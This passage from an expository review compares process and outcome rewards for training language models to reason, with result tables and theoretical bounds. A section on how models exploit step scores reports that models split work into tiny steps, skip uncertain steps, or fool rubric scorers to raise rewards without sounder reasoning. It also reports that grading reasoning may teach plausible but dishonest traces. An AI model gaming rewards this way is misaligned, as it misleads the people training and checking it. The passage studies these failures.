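Training on a few good examples before reinforcement learning also raised both measures. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had fallen almost to zero, the researchers first trained the model on 64 worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. By the end of reinforcement learning, CIR was about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples, and SR was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1.

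Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid, so the faulty delivery solution can earn a total of 2 with the SR reward, the same as a sound one. A wrong but clearly written solution can earn 1, as much as a right answer with vague steps. These rewards make reasoning easier to inspect, which could help a separate checker find compensating errors, but they don't penalize the errors.

### When process reward made reasoning less valid

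Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared outcome and process rewards on GSM8K, using a model with half a billion parameters. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for running much longer than the reference. They also tried weighted mixtures:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}.$$

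Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the process reward, not a penalty. Trace validity is the share of solutions whose reasoning has no contradictions, invalid operations or unsupported jumps, whether or not the answer is right.

| Training | Right answers | Trace validity | Difference in length from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 0.56 | 3.0 steps |
| Outcome reward | 53.8% | 0.40 | 3.6 steps |
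| Process reward | 63.7% | 0.22 | 6.5 steps |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 0.60 | 3.5 steps |

The process reward gave the highest accuracy and the lowest validity. A step that matches the reference has the right number but may not follow from the previous step. The model wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves. These results are the opposite of the claim in the paper's abstract that process reward leads to more valid steps.

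The mixture looks much better than either reward alone, but the evidence is thin. The researchers measured validity on only 45 problems and trained each version once. A validity of 0.60 means 27 valid solutions, two more than the untrained model produced. Accuracy did not rise steadily with the share of process reward. An equal mixture reached 57.4 per cent, but a mixture with only 10 per cent process reward reached 49.3 per cent, less than outcome reward alone. The safest conclusion is that a process reward can raise accuracy without making the reasoning sounder.

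### How models exploit step scores

Rewarding steps gives a model more ways to score well without reasoning well. Liu and colleagues first gave credit for every token before the first error. The model learned to split its work into many tiny steps, so more text counted as correct before the checker found a mistake. They stopped most of this by withholding credit from the last part of each error-free opening, up to a number of tokens equal to the question's length.

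Ding and colleagues saw the opposite behaviour when they rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error. The model wrote only the steps it was confident about and skipped the rest. Its accuracy rose faster at first than with the outcome reward, then stalled.

Both failures came from rewards that depended on how much of a solution was correct. Ding and colleagues' final design is harder to exploit because the checker gives only one verdict and can only lower the reward of a right answer. If the model learned to fool the checker every time, flawed positives would earn 1, as they do with an outcome reward, and wrong answers would still earn −1. But if a rubric reward replaces the outcome reward, a wrong solution that fools the scorer can earn full marks.

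Training a model on a grader's scores of its reasoning may also make that reasoning less honest. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that rewarding plausible-looking reasoning can teach a model to produce it regardless of how it reached its answer.

### Cost and exploration

Cost was once the main objection to process rewards, because people had to label the steps. Automatic checkers have weakened that objection considerably. Ding and colleagues report that their checker added less than 20 per cent to training time. The checker took up a smaller share of the time for models that write long solutions, because its output stayed at 3,000 to 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues' checker, which outputs only a score for each reasoning step, made each training step take about 10 per cent longer.

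Rubrics also take fairly little compute, since Gemini has to write only one per problem. Mang and colleagues estimate that scoring every step directly with Gemini would take about 200 calls per problem, for ten solutions of twenty steps each. But they had to discard problems where Gemini's own answer was wrong, so the method needs a model that can already solve the problem. That is a more serious limit than the number of calls, because training is most valuable on problems that existing models can't solve.

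Strict grading might also discourage useful exploration. A model working on a hard problem may have to try a doubtful idea, find the mistake and go back. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) penalizes invalid reasoning with a weight of 0.40 and needless backtracking with a weight of 0.25, even in solutions with right answers. A judge that mistakes a useful check for needless backtracking would discourage the model from checking its work. Ding and colleagues also treat heavy reliance on self-correction as a flaw, and their model's solutions became shorter as training went on. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model, which stays fixed during training, may undervalue valid methods it has not seen.

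So far there is little sign that process rewards make models give up on unusual approaches. Doing so should lower a model's success rate over many attempts, but Pass@1024 rose with the rubrics, and Liu and colleagues' method raised Pass@128 on AIME problems for all three models, for example from 53.3 to 59.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B-Base. Rubrics can also allow for different methods, as Mang and colleagues intended theirs to. However, these tests used problems with known solutions, so they might not reveal a loss of originality on harder ones.

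### Can final results replace judgements of the steps?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions, final results are almost as informative as step-by-step rewards. In their setting, an attempt has $H$ steps. Each step earns a reward $r^*(s_h, a_h)$ that depends on the current state $s_h$ and the action $a_h$. Process data include every one of these rewards, while outcome data include only their total:

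$$R = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r^*(s_h, a_h).$$

From $n$ recorded attempts, a learner estimates the step rewards by finding the function whose totals best fit the recorded ones. It then uses this function to predict the average total of a new policy, or way of choosing actions. With high probability, the error in this prediction is at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log |\mathcal{R}|}{n}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. $C$ measures how well the data cover the new policy, and is the largest factor by which any state-action pair is more common under that policy than in the data. For a fixed $C$, doubling the number of steps requires at most about eight times as much data for the same guarantee. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome data may require more examples but need not be fundamentally worse.

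This is surprising because errors in the estimated step rewards could cancel in the totals. To address this, the proof compares different paths to the same state. What happens after that state does not depend on the path taken to it, so if the accumulated error varied between paths, later errors could not cancel it on all of them, and some totals would be wrong.

Errors in the estimated rewards of individual steps can still cancel. For example, adding 0.5 to the estimated reward of every first step and subtracting 0.5 from that of every second step leaves all the totals unchanged. The theorem's guarantee of accurate totals therefore does not extend to the estimates for individual steps.

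It also assumes that the recorded result is the sum of the step rewards. If those rewards measure soundness, the faulty delivery solution should have a lower total than a sound one, but an answer checker gives both the same score. The assumption holds if the last step gets the whole reward for a right answer and every other step gets zero. But then the step rewards contain no information about soundness, so learning them perfectly would not help find compensating errors. Jia and colleagues themselves list being able to correct mistakes in solutions that reach the right answer as an advantage of process data.

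Coverage is another difficulty. Suppose each of ten steps is a choice between two actions, the recorded attempts choose at random, and the new policy always takes the first action. If the state does not depend on earlier choices, $C$ is 2. But a language model's state is usually the whole text so far, which includes every earlier choice, so $C$ is $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss training a model token by token. Different texts also never lead to the same state, so there are no merging paths that could be used to find errors that cancel.

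The result also concerns data that someone has already collected. For a learner that gathers its own data, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under suitable conditions. But it also gives a two-step problem where outcome feedback requires exponentially more attempts than step feedback as the number of parameters in the reward grows. Liu and colleagues prove a similar gap for a tree of reasoning steps with few correct paths. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as $2^H/H$ with a reward only at the end, but at most roughly in proportion to $H$ with credit for sound openings. These results are about how fast a model learns to succeed, which it can do by unsound steps.

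Jia and colleagues also studied process rewards calculated from outcomes. They proved that a step's advantage, here meaning the change it makes to the expected final reward, can serve as a process reward without changing which policy is best. In the delivery group, half of all attempts reach the right answer, as do three of the four that take the discount as 20 and one of the three that take it as 15. Using these shares as the chances of success gives:

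| Solution | Advantage of the discount step | Advantage of the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Both errors | −0.17 | +0.67 | +0.50 |

The false discount loses credit, but leaving out delivery earns it back. The two totals must be equal because each is the final reward minus the same starting chance of success.
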